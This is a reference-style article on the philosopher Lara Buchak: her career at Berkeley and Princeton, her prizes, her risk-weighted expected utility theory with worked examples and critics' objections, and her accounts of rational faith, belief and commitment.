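# Lara Buchak: career and work in decision theory, epistemology and ethics

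## Education, academic posts and honours

Lara Buchak (born 1981) is an American philosopher and a professor of philosophy at Princeton University. Her main field is decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. The standard theory ranks options by their average value. Buchak argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than this average does, and she sets out a formal theory of this weighting in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

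She also works in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), in ethics, and in the philosophy of religion, where she mainly studies what faith is and when a rational person can have it. Another of her interests is social choice theory, the study of how a group should reach one decision when its members want different things.

### From Harvard to Berkeley

Buchak earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and mathematics from Harvard in 2003 and a doctorate in philosophy from Princeton in 2009, according to Princeton University's *Philosophy professor and graduate alumna Lara Buchak receives Barry Prize* (2026). Wikipedia names Philip Pettit and Adam Elga as her doctoral advisers. On his Princeton page, Elga lists decision and game theory first among his interests and includes a past course on folk psychology, decision theory and moral philosophy that he taught with Pettit.

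Her first long post was at the University of California, Berkeley. She taught there for 12 years, according to both the American Philosophical Association's *APA Announces Winners of the Inaugural Alvin Plantinga Prize* and NYU's *Risk and Ambiguity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2021), the notice of a talk she gave in New York. She left for Princeton in 2020, so twelve full years would put her start in 2008, a year before her doctorate. American departments sometimes appoint people who are still finishing a dissertation, but the figure may also be rounded.

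Buchak was still an assistant professor when she wrote *Risk and Rationality*, judging by the author note in Abbey's listing of the book. She was an associate professor by April 2016, when she explained the book's argument to a general audience in *Featured Philosop-her* (Buchak 2016), so she was probably promoted within about three years of the book's publication. That rank ordinarily carries tenure at Berkeley.

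Other philosophers soon began discussing the book. In April 2014 the Pacific division of the American Philosophical Association held an "Author Meets Critics" session on it in San Diego. Before the session, Richard Pettigrew, one of the critics, predicted in M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) that the book would be at the centre of several debates in decision theory over the next few years. Also in April, Buchak discussed everyday risks on the radio, in Philosophy Talk's *Risky Business* (2014). In 2015 she replied to Pettigrew and another critic, Rachael Briggs, in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*.

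At Berkeley, Buchak also wrote on subjects other than risk. According to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch, in 2014 she published on how outright belief relates to degrees of confidence, on rational faith, and on sceptical theism, the view that humans are in no position to judge what reasons God might have for permitting evil. Her chapter on decision theory in *The Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy* followed in 2016. She also taught a graduate seminar on how one ought to be religious if one takes current science seriously, according to ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists. In 2019, towards the end of this period, she gave lectures in Oxford that extended her work on risk to charitable giving.

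### Princeton since 2020

The philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Buchak from Berkeley to Princeton* that Buchak had accepted a "senior offer" from Princeton. She began there as a full professor in autumn 2020, eleven years after earning her doctorate in the same department.

She regularly teaches an undergraduate lecture course called "Philosophy, Religion, and Existential Commitments", which draws between 100 and 200 students. According to Princeton University, she describes its subject as "how to live your practical life, given your commitments". She also teaches graduate seminars on ethics and decision theory, and taught the decision theory seminar with Elga in spring 2024.

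Buchak spent the autumn of 2026 on sabbatical, reading philosophers of the past, especially the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Her scholarship and teaching had centred on contemporary philosophy, and she wanted to see how earlier writers had approached the same problems. She describes her own work as being about commitment and risk-taking, above all in high-stakes decisions that a person makes only once. Kierkegaard, she said, wrote on all those questions "but in a really different style". He is a natural choice for Buchak, whose work on her two main subjects, risk and faith, has mostly reached different readers.

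Buchak told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape that people who know her laugh when she says she specialises in decision theory, because she is terrible at making quick decisions. "I had to get a PhD and I still don't know," she joked.

### Prizes and memberships

In February 2022 the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, gave Buchak its first Alvin Plantinga Prize, worth $10,000, for "Faith and Traditions", an essay on why people stay loyal to a tradition, religious or otherwise, and why they break with it. The prize, named after an American philosopher of religion and funded by the Bossenbroek Family Foundation, is for an original essay on theism or closely related questions. Peter Graham, who chaired the association's committee on lectures, publications and research, praised Buchak's essay for reaching the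 surprising conclusion that behaviour which looks dogmatic from outside can come from rational faith. Charity Anderson of Baylor University and Aaron Segal of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem received honourable mentions of $5,000 each.

Her other two honours come from the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, a learned society that dates from 2023. Columbia University's *Professor Katja Vogt honored at American Academy of Sciences and Letters Ceremony* (2025) describes it as an independent, non-partisan non-profit organisation. The academy says it honours "intellectual courage" as well as scholarly excellence. In a speech included in the academy's *2025 Investiture Ceremony* (2025), its president, Donald Landry, argued that the civil pursuit of truth had come under challenge in recent years, at some universities more than others. He said the academy therefore looks for scholars with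 an "independent and courageous cast of mind".

Buchak was one of 60 people the academy admitted as members in 2025. It gave her one of its ten Barry Prizes for Distinguished Intellectual Achievement for 2026, each worth $50,000, at the Library of Congress in Washington on 4 November that year. The other winners included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Jane Kamensky. In its citation, the academy praised her "pathbreaking contributions to decision theory" and listed epistemology, game theory, free will, moral norms and "the transcendent" among the problems she had worked on.

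The association awarded the Plantinga Prize by comparing essays for clarity, rigour and originality, whereas the Barry Prize rewards a career. According to the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *2025 Barry Prize for Distinguished Intellectual Achievement* (2025), members nominate candidates and the board appoints the winners. The Barry Prize shows that Buchak is known well beyond philosophy, but it is a less direct guide than the Plantinga Prize to what specialists think of her arguments.

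Buchak welcomed the prize as a chance to explain how her work bears on everyday life. She told Princeton University that she had defended "some common-sense answers" to questions about decision, uncertainty and commitment, and that what ordinary people do "has a lot of merit to it". The remark fits her work on risk. Many people give the worst case more weight than an average would, and the standard theory of rational choice has trouble accounting for this.

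### Utility, credence and expected utility

That standard theory is expected utility theory. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, calls it the field's "reigning orthodoxy". The theory takes a person's aims as given and sets out how to pursue them consistently. Philosophers also use "rational" to mean having beliefs that fit the evidence. Somebody who believes that aliens have invaded their body may be perfectly consistent and still be irrational in this sense. Decision theorists mostly leave such cases aside. As Buchak put it on Mindscape, they ask what people should do if they already know what they want and how likely various things are to happen.

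Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that could bring either A or C. Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to settle the choice, because it depends on how much better A is than B and how likely each result of the gamble is.

Decision theorists work with two sets of numbers, utilities and credences. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true or will happen, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To find an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each result it could have by the person's credence that this result will come about, then add up the products. According to expected utility theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

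Buchak's own example is a choice between $50 for sure and the flip of a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Take a person whose utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the one before. Then $100 can have a utility of 100, $50 a utility of 50, and nothing a utility of 0:

- Expected utility of the sure $50: 1 × 50 = 50
- Expected utility of the coin flip: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50

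The two options come out equal, so on the standard theory this person must be indifferent between them, but most people prefer the $50.

Expected utility theory explains a preference for a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to the person than the first. If the first adds 50 units of utility and the second only 30, then $100 has a utility of 80 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 40, which is less than the 50 from the sure thing. Utility of this kind rises more and more slowly as money increases, so its graph is concave. This explanation is often a good one. A millionaire and a person in poverty can reasonably differ over which coin flips to accept, because the same sum matters more to the poorer person.

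A rational person can also have the opposite taste. People often pay more for insurance than their average loss. If a house has a one in 100 chance of a fire, they will pay more than a hundredth of its value to insure it. People may also pay more than a dollar for a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning a million dollars. Expected utility theory allows either choice, as long as a single set of utilities and credences fits all the person's preferences.

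Decision theorists usually infer a person's utilities from the choices that person would make. Carroll suspected that this was circular, since the theory defines rational preferences in terms of utility and then infers utility from preferences. Buchak answers that a person can start with a few simple preferences they are sure of, such as those between coin flips for modest sums, discard any that conflict on reflection, and use the resulting utilities as a guide in harder cases like poker or the stock market. She does not suppose that people have exact figures in mind. Someone may feel no differently about a 60% and a 61% chance of heads and can still draw general lessons from the theory.

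She is warier of a further step that some theorists take, treating utility as only a summary of choices. If someone insists that every dollar is worth the same to them but still prefers the sure $50, these theorists have to reply that the person is mistaken about their own utilities. Buchak finds that reply more questionable than it seems. If utility measures how much a person really values things, then caution about gambles might have some source other than the declining value of money.

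Buchak has addressed two common misunderstandings of decision theory. First, utility covers whatever a person cares about, not just self-interest, so a perfect altruist maximises utility too, by assigning high utility to what is good for others. Second, the theory sets a standard for which choices are rational, but doesn't require people to calculate before they act. A driver who stopped to calculate expected utilities with a car coming straight at them would be hit before they finished. The theory leaves open what method or rule of thumb will best help people meet the standard.

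Buchak treats people's actual behaviour as evidence about what the standard of rational choice should be, though it does not settle the question. When many people depart from the orthodox theory, a philosopher has to either show why they are being irrational or change the theory. Practically everyone in the field agrees that rational choices must be consistent with one another, but Buchak disagrees with the orthodox view about what consistency requires.

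## Her theory of rational risk-taking

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is rational but denies that rationality requires it. She argues that a rational person's caution need not always come from how much they value the possible outcomes.

### The standard account of caution

The falling value of extra money explains many refusals to gamble. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) gives the example of someone who has only $100 and whose utility is the square root of their wealth. They are offered a coin flip that would either win them $200 or lose them $100, for an average gain of $50. Keeping the $100 has a utility of 10, while the flip has an expected utility of half the square root of 300, about 8.7, so they should refuse. If they had $10,000, they should accept the same flip, and neither answer requires a separate attitude to risk.

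The theory also rests on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when some set of credences and utilities represents that person as maximising expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries must prefer apples to cherries. Anyone who thinks a rational person can depart from expected utility therefore has to say which of Savage's conditions that person may break.

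Small bets are a problem for this account. Thoma cites a result by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about someone who, however rich or poor, would turn down a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10. If this person maximises expected utility, they must also refuse any coin flip that could lose them $100, even if it could win them a billion. The account can explain the first refusal only if the value of extra money falls so fast that huge sums add almost nothing. Many people would refuse the small bet but gladly accept the large one, so the falling value of money can't fully explain their caution.

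### How the risk function works

Buchak's explanation is that some people care more about what happens if things go badly. In her 2016 summary of the book, she describes a choice between an ordinary job, with a utility of 1, and an attempt at a career in music, which has a 10% chance of success. Success would have a utility of 21 and failure a utility of 0. The attempt has an expected utility of 2.1, so on the standard theory it would be irrational to take the job. But a person might give the best 10% of the possibilities only 1% of the weight in the decision. The attempt is then worth 0.21 to them, so they take the job. They still put the chance of success at 10% and its utility at 21.

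Buchak describes this as a trade-off between two virtues: prudence, which guards against things turning out too badly, and venturesomeness, which leaves room for something great. Her formula represents the trade-off with a risk function, *r*. It turns the probability of doing at least this well into a weight, and it rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. Number an option's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or better. The option's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then:

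REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by *r*(*p*), the weight given to the probability *p* of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A person with a convex function, such as Buchak's usual example *r*(*p*) = *p*², is risk-avoidant, meaning that worse outcomes get more weight than they would in expected utility.

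One of her examples is a trip to the beach that could turn out in three ways, with utilities of 2, 3 and 6 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance of getting at least 3 is 0.8, and the chance of getting 6 is 0.4:

- Expected utility: (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4
- REU with *r*(*p*) = *p*²: 2 + (0.8² × 1) + (0.4² × 3) = 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12

In effect, the worst outcome now carries 36% of the weight instead of 20%, and the best carries 16% instead of 40%.

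These weights depend on how an outcome ranks among the others, so the same improvement can matter more for one outcome than for another. In a review of the book, the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2016) considers a coin flip that wins or loses $1. A person with this risk function, for whom every dollar has the same value, would pay up to 50 cents to avoid the flip. Adding 67 cents to the losing outcome would be enough to make them accept it, but it would take an extra $2 on the winning outcome to do the same.

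Buchak leaves the choice of risk function to the individual. One person may want a life without many disasters, and another may stake everything on a small chance of achieving their highest goals. But a single risk function, together with one set of utilities and credences, has to fit all of a person's preferences. Buchak proves a theorem, modelled on Savage's, that gives conditions under which preferences uniquely determine the risk function and the credences.

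Thoma points out that Buchak's formula is formally equivalent to a model that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982, of a kind now called rank-dependent. Most alternatives to expected utility began as descriptions of how people actually choose. Buchak's contribution was to argue that choosing as the rank-dependent model describes is rational. She interprets the risk function as representing how a person pursues their goals under uncertainty.

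### The Allais choices

Her main example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a lottery that draws one of 100 tickets, with these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Most people prefer A, a certain $1 million, to B, a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer D, a 10% chance of $5 million, to C, an 11% chance of $1 million.

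Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets drop out of the comparison. Such a person therefore prefers A to B only if 0.11 × *u*($1m) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0). Tickets 12 to 100 also drop out of the choice between C and D, so the person prefers D to C only if 0.11 × *u*($1m) is less than that same sum.

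Buchak's formula allows both preferences. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let *r*(*p*) = *p*²:

- A: 1
- B: (0.99² × 1) + (0.1² × 1) = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

In one pair, ticket 1 raises the chance of winning at least $1 million from 99% to 100%, which adds 0.0199 to the weight given to winning that much. In the other, it raises the chance from 10% to 11%, which adds only 0.0021. The ticket therefore counts more than nine times as much when it removes the last chance of getting nothing.

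### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can reply that the table leaves out how much worse it may be to get nothing after turning down a certain million than to get nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. With the utilities above, an expected utility maximiser would choose A over B if "nothing, after passing up a sure million" had a utility below −9, and could still choose D over C.

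Pettigrew (2015) takes this strategy much further in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory*. He argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If he is right, the Allais choices give no reason to abandon the orthodox theory.

Buchak rejects this redescription because she thinks explaining preferences with three factors is different from explaining them with two more complicated ones. A utility for "nothing, after passing up a sure million" combines how much a person wants money with how they feel about taking chances to get it, and her theory keeps these separate. She has a good point about people who expect no special regret but still prefer A and D, since redescription has to attribute to them a feeling they may not have. Redescription also weakens the standard theory as a test of consistency, because the theory rules out far fewer patterns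 of choice if the value of a prize can vary with the gamble it came from.

Buchak's theory also faces difficulties over how outcomes are described. The value of a million dollars to someone depends on how the rest of their life goes, which is uncertain too. In *Risk writ large* (2017), Thoma and Weisberg argue that her theory properly applies only to a "grand world", in which the outcomes include everything that matters to the person. They find that the model in her book becomes risk-seeking when the Allais gambles are described in one natural way that meets this requirement. Buchak offered two answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and Thoma and Weisberg rejected both, on technical and philosophical grounds, in *No escape from Allais* (2019). Their result weakens her claim to have explained the most famous example of the kind of caution her theory permits, though it doesn't show that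 such caution is irrational.

### Giving up the sure-thing principle

Buchak rejects Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them should depend only on what happens otherwise. The usual Allais choices violate it, since tickets 12 to 100 give the same result for both options in each pair. Buchak answers that those tickets still matter to a cautious person, because they determine whether an option guarantees a million.

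She does accept the weaker principle that a rational person prefers one option to another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and better in some cases that could really happen. This doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because A is better on ticket 1 and B is better on tickets 2 to 11.

Ahmed thinks the weaker principle is too weak. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y and must choose one before a coin is flipped. If it lands heads, they get the ticket they chose, and if it lands tails, they get a fixed prize. It seems obvious that they should choose X, but Buchak's principles do not guarantee it.

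Briggs also objects that without the sure-thing principle, a bet no longer has a stable value of its own. Its value depends on what other risks the person is running, so people can't easily break a complicated decision into parts and assess each separately. Buchak largely concedes this, and she relies on it to answer another objection, about risk-seeking people. Someone with the risk function *r*(*p*) = √*p* would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Buying both would cost $1.40 and return $1 either way. Buchak replies that this person would not buy both, because once they hold the first ticket, the second would turn a gamble they like into a certain loss.

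Choices made over time are harder to defend. A cautious person with the utilities and risk function from the Allais example prefers A to B. If they learn that the winning ticket is among the first 11, B gives them a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, with an REU of about 1.65, and they will switch to B. If they learn that it is one of the others, A and B pay the same. If they can pay $1 to avoid learning either fact before they choose, they will, because they foresee the switch and don't want it to happen. They then choose A and end up with $999,999. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A would keep the dollar, because the news could not lead them to choose anything worse.

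Buchak offers two defences. People who make a plan and stick to it, whom decision theorists call resolute, can listen to the news and take A anyway, so they lose nothing. Others, called sophisticated choosers, choose each step based on what they expect to do later. Buchak argues that they aren't wasting money either, because listening and then taking A is not an option they really have. For them, the information is "not worth the risk", since even true information can mislead. If ticket 1 is about to win, learning that the winner is among the first 11 raises their credence in tickets 2 to 11 from 10% to 91%, so they choose B and get nothing.

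Ahmed disagrees, arguing that an option is available to anyone who would take it if they wanted to, even if they predict that they won't want to. He compares the cautious chooser to a drinker who would like one glass of wine but abstains because one glass always leads to a second. The comparison is not exact, since the drinker's tastes change, whereas the chooser wants the same outcomes throughout and only gains information. But both give up something they would have preferred because they don't trust their later choices. Being resolute is the safer defence for Buchak, but it leads to a different problem.

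### Long runs of gambles

Thoma's objection starts with a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together, which have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Under expected utility theory, this pair of choices is irrational if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets.

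Buchak's theory seems to vindicate the colleague. If every dollar is worth the same to him and *r*(*p*) = *p*², one bet has an REU of −25, but a hundred together have an REU of more than 4,000. Even a package of three is worth taking. Buchak proves in her book that as the number of bets grows, the REU per bet approaches the expected utility of a single bet.

Thoma uses this result against her. People rarely face a hundred gambles at once, but they face many over a lifetime. Suppose someone chooses each day between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that might be late or early. If they think about two days together, they could rationally cycle on both, but if they think about three, they could rationally take the train every time. Thoma argues that rational people should try to choose as they would if they considered all their decisions together. A resolute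 person who does this will treat small risks almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Samuelson's colleague should then accept the single bet, because it is one of many he will face.

Buchak's defenders could say that people are free to consider their choices one at a time, or that they need not always stick to their plans. Thoma answers that the same risk function would then permit almost any pattern of behaviour. It would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence, and it would give people little guidance.

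Her argument is strongest for everyday gambles, which are numerous and mostly independent of one another. It has less force against the high-stakes, one-off decisions that interest Buchak most, such as choosing a career, because people don't make them often enough for the gains and losses to average out. But it undercuts Buchak's explanation of why people refuse small bets, and those refusals are among the best evidence that the diminishing value of each extra dollar can't explain all caution.

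### Choosing between equally good options

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids too many reasonable preferences, but they think she gave up the wrong part of it. Their objection relies on betweenness, the condition that a person who is indifferent between two options should be indifferent between either option and letting chance decide between them. Ryan Doody (2023), in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, shows that risk-avoidant people who follow Buchak's theory will often refuse to settle a tie by flipping a coin.

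Suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and every dollar has the same value. Then $25 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing both have an REU of 25. If the person flips a coin to decide between them, they face a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100. The REU of this mixture is only 18.75, so they would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the coin flip.

Buchak's formula ranks the mixture below both the original gamble and the sure $25, which is hard to explain as prudence. The mixture has half the gamble's risk of paying nothing, and its average payout is higher than $25. A cautious person might well rank it between the two.

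Bottomley and Williamson also object that Buchak's theory gives a person the same risk function whether they are gambling with loose change or with millions. They prefer weighted-linear utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on the outcome rather than its rank. In this theory, an option's value is a weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and mixing two options with the same average leaves that average unchanged. The theory still lets a rational person give bad outcomes extra weight, so anyone who accepts the objection can keep Buchak's central claim about caution while rejecting her formula.

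## Her work on belief and religious faith

Buchak thinks of faith as a way of taking risks. People with faith risk something on a claim they can't be sure of, without waiting for more evidence. Her decision theory helps explain how this can be rational, because it sometimes allows a cautious person to turn down free information.

### Faith as commitment

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012), Buchak looks for a single attitude behind both religious faith and everyday remarks such as "I have faith in you". She argues that people can have faith in a claim only if it matters to them and their evidence leaves it uncertain. Someone might tell a friend "I have faith that you passed", but not after seeing the exam result. *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* (2014) adds that the person must view the claim favourably. One can have faith that a friend will quit smoking, but not that the friend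 will keep smoking.

By her definition, a person who acts on such a claim shows faith in it if two things are true:

- The act is a risk on the claim: they prefer it to some alternative if the claim is true, and prefer the alternative if it is false.
- They would rather commit to the act now than put off the decision until they have looked at more evidence.

In one of Buchak's examples, a man finds an envelope that he knows will either clear his wife of infidelity or suggest that she is cheating. He shows faith in her by leaving it closed. He can still have faith if he opens it in front of others to prove his confidence, as long as his commitment doesn't depend on its contents. Similarly, a theologian with faith can keep studying the evidence for God.

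Faith is different from confidence. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret without checking, while Erin first asks a third party about him. Both end up telling him, but only Ann acts on faith.

Buchak considers several other definitions of faith. One is that faith is believing something more strongly than the evidence warrants, which she agrees would be irrational. Another is that it is acting as if one were certain. On that definition, a person with faith in God ought to risk $1 million to win a penny if God exists, and she doubts that any religious ethics would require that. A third is that it is being certain before looking at the evidence. This leaves out the feeling of risk, since people who take a leap of faith know that it could turn out badly.

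The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in Why Evolution Is True's *Tania Lombrozo part 2* (2013) that Buchak made faith rational by a "semantic trick", redefining "faith" and "rational" until they fitted together. She wrote to him, and he reported in Why Evolution Is True's *Lara Buchak replies* (2013) that she thought their disagreement might come partly from a lack of clarity in her paper. They seem to disagree more about the word "faith" than about what is rational. Her definition fits how people talk about faith in friends and spouses, but many religious people use the word for confidence that goes beyond their evidence, and her 2012 paper doesn't defend that.

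Nor does she defend blind faith. According to Buchak, an act of faith is rational only under three conditions:

- The person's credence in the claim is already high enough, given what is at stake.
- Waiting would have significant costs, or the person is risk-avoidant.
- Any evidence against the claim would probably be inconclusive.

Waiting is harmful when a partner has given an ultimatum about marriage, or when injured people need to be driven to hospital in a van that might not start. It can also do some harm in less urgent cases. For example, someone who would be happier as a monk if God exists loses a little of that life with each day of hesitation. The third condition is easier to meet when a person already has a lot of evidence (in Buchak's words, "one must first climb the ladder before kicking it away"), because a single new piece is then less likely to change their mind.

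### Refusing free evidence

A theorem supports the view that one should always follow the total evidence. Suppose someone can either choose now or first make a free observation, update their credences and then choose. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that for a person who maximises expected utility, making the observation first is never worse, and is better if some possible result would change their choice. The evidence might mislead them, but the chance that it will improve their choice always outweighs that risk.

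Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that rational people sometimes have reason not to look. Her 2012 paper supplies utilities for a typical case. Telling a friend a secret is worth 10 if the friend keeps it and 0 if not, while saying nothing is worth 1. Suppose the person is 90% sure of the friend and could ask a third party. There is a 10% chance of a bad report, which would lower their credence to 30%, and a good report would raise it to about 97%. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², they would say nothing after a bad report, since telling would then be worth only 0.9. Before asking, their options compare as follows:

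- Tell without asking: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1
- Ask first: (0.97² × 1) + (0.87² × 9) ≈ 7.75

Here 97% is the chance of avoiding a betrayal and 87% is the chance of telling a secret that the friend keeps. The cautious person would rather not ask, because a bad report could well be wrong and would still stop them from confiding in a trustworthy friend. An expected utility maximiser would tell the secret even after a bad report, so they would have no reason to ask or to avoid asking. Buchak's third condition matters because both of them would want to ask if a bad report would instead lower the credence to 5%.

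A resolute person could ask whether someone is trustworthy, hear a bad report and tell them the secret anyway. Buchak can count this as faith too, since the decision never depended on the answer.

Buchak also distinguishes what serves a person's goals from what helps them find the truth. She could therefore say that refusing free evidence is sometimes practically rational but still an intellectual failing. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that this response fails. They judge an inquiry by how accurate it is likely to make a person's credences, and they argue that someone who is rationally cautious about money should be cautious about accuracy too. They show that such a person should sometimes avoid free evidence even if only accuracy matters. They leave open whether this is a reason to reject Buchak's kind of caution or to accept that avoiding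 evidence can be intellectually respectable.

In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright argue that, on Buchak's model, it can be rational for members of dominant social groups to stay ignorant of their own privileges, even when the information is free. Her theory covers only whether getting the information would serve a person's own aims, so it doesn't settle whether they owe it to others to get it.

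### Why blame needs belief

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), Buchak argues against a popular view that a rational person believes a claim exactly when their credence in it is above some threshold, such as 95%. She uses a story about a theft to make her argument.

Buchak thinks that a high credence isn't always enough to justify belief. Suppose someone leaves a seminar room and comes back to find their iPhone gone, and only Jake and Barbara were there. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the owner's credence that Jake took it should be about 91%, and if the owner had to bet, they should bet on him. But Buchak thinks the owner shouldn't believe that Jake did it. Jake could fairly complain that the owner has no evidence about him in particular. Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal, but a witness who is right 90% of the time reports seeing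 Jake take the phone. The owner's credence should then be slightly lower, yet it seems reasonable for them to believe that Jake is the thief.

No threshold can explain this, because the higher credence is the one that doesn't support belief. The stakes are the same in both versions, so a threshold that varies with the stakes can't explain it either. Buchak suggests that the difference depends on how the evidence is connected to the crime. If Jake stole the phone, the theft led to the witness's report, but it didn't make him a man. Credences measure how strongly one thing indicates another and can't in general show which caused which. She concludes that a rational person's beliefs can't be calculated from their credences alone.

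One possible reply, that a credence based on statistics is less stable than one based on testimony, does not hold in two court cases that Buchak compares. In both, a bus hits a car at night. In the first, the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the buses of the colour involved. In the second, two companies run equal numbers, and a witness who is right 75% of the time names one of them. If a new witness, also right 75% of the time, then blames the other company, the credence falls from 80% to 57% in the first case and from 75% to 50% in the second.

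Philosophers who want to do without belief could accept all this and say that credence is the only attitude a rational person needs. Buchak replies that blame depends on belief. If people blamed one another according to their credences, they would multiply the seriousness of an offence by their credence that the person committed it. In practice, someone who is 99% sure that a person stole a candy bar feels mildly indignant, while someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a person robbed a hungry orphan withholds blame, even though the multiplication might give a higher figure for the robbery.

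A defender of credence can treat blame as a decision and give a large negative moral value to blaming people because of the group they belong to. Buchak answers that a high enough credence would outweigh any finite negative value, but it seems wrong to blame someone on such grounds even if 99.9% of their group steal. Her opponents can accept that a high enough credence justifies blame, which she admits may not change ordinary judgements very radically. They can also point out that a witness's reliability is itself a statistic, and that accusers who rely on the witness in the iPhone case would be wrong slightly more often than those who rely on the base rate. Buchak's examples show convincingly that people don't blame by credence alone, but it is harder to establish whether they are right not to. She suggests that resenting someone partly involves seeing them as guilty, which a high credence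 doesn't involve.

The relation between belief and credence also affects what faith requires. Buchak points out that if belief requires certainty, people can have faith only in things they aren't justified in believing. If a high credence is enough for belief, people can have faith with or without believing. It could even be rational to act on a claim one disbelieves, when the act would be much better than the alternatives if the claim is true and only slightly worse if it is false. In *Belief, credence, and faith*, Elizabeth Jackson argues that some evidence bears more on belief and some more on credence. If faith responds mainly to the first kind, she says, it can go beyond the evidence without being irrational.

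### Loyalty to a tradition

It can be rational to make a commitment but irrational to keep it. In the example of the secret, telling the friend is the best choice at first but not after a bad report. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), Buchak argues that faith also involves keeping a commitment when contrary evidence appears, and that this lets people finish long, risky projects they might otherwise give up. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan, in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, find an early and a later theory of faith in her writings, though they allow that these may be two versions of one theory.

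*Faith and Traditions*, the essay that won the Plantinga Prize, applies her account of faith to religions, moral theories, political allegiances and scientific paradigms. People who belong to a tradition often resist evidence against it, people from different traditions draw different conclusions from the same facts, and leaving a tradition feels like a sudden break. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, held that rival paradigms use such different concepts that neither makes sense from inside the other. Buchak doubts that this explains every case, since atheists and Christians often understand each other's claims. She argues that rational faith can produce all three patterns.

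She treats believing as an act with its own utilities. A true belief is worth 1, a false one 0, and staying agnostic is worth *M*, somewhere between a half and 1. An uncommitted person should believe a claim only if their credence in it is above *M*. Commitment adds a benefit, *b*, if the belief is true, because committed people can stop reopening the question, work out the belief's consequences with others who share it, and rely on it in projects that take years. They may also lose an amount, *d*, if they back out. After evidence that would make an uncommitted person agnostic, committed people should keep the belief as long as their credence is above (*M* − *d*) / (1 + *b*).

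If *M* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, an uncommitted person should become agnostic once their credence falls to 80%, but a committed one can keep believing until it falls to 40%. The committed person's credence could fall from 90% to 50% without any change in what they believe. Two people committed to opposite views could share all their evidence, both arrive at 50%, and still disagree. When a committed person's credence drops below 40%, they give up the belief all at once, even if the evidence against it built up slowly.

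Buchak first used this model in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement* (2021), which is about how people should respond when equally capable and well-informed people disagree with them. Goldberg had raised the problem of religious disagreement in an online symposium that he and Dougherty led on her 2012 paper. Many philosophers think such disagreement should make people less confident, while others think people may stay as confident as they were. Buchak accepts that it can significantly change the balance of evidence but argues that a committed person can sometimes keep the belief anyway.

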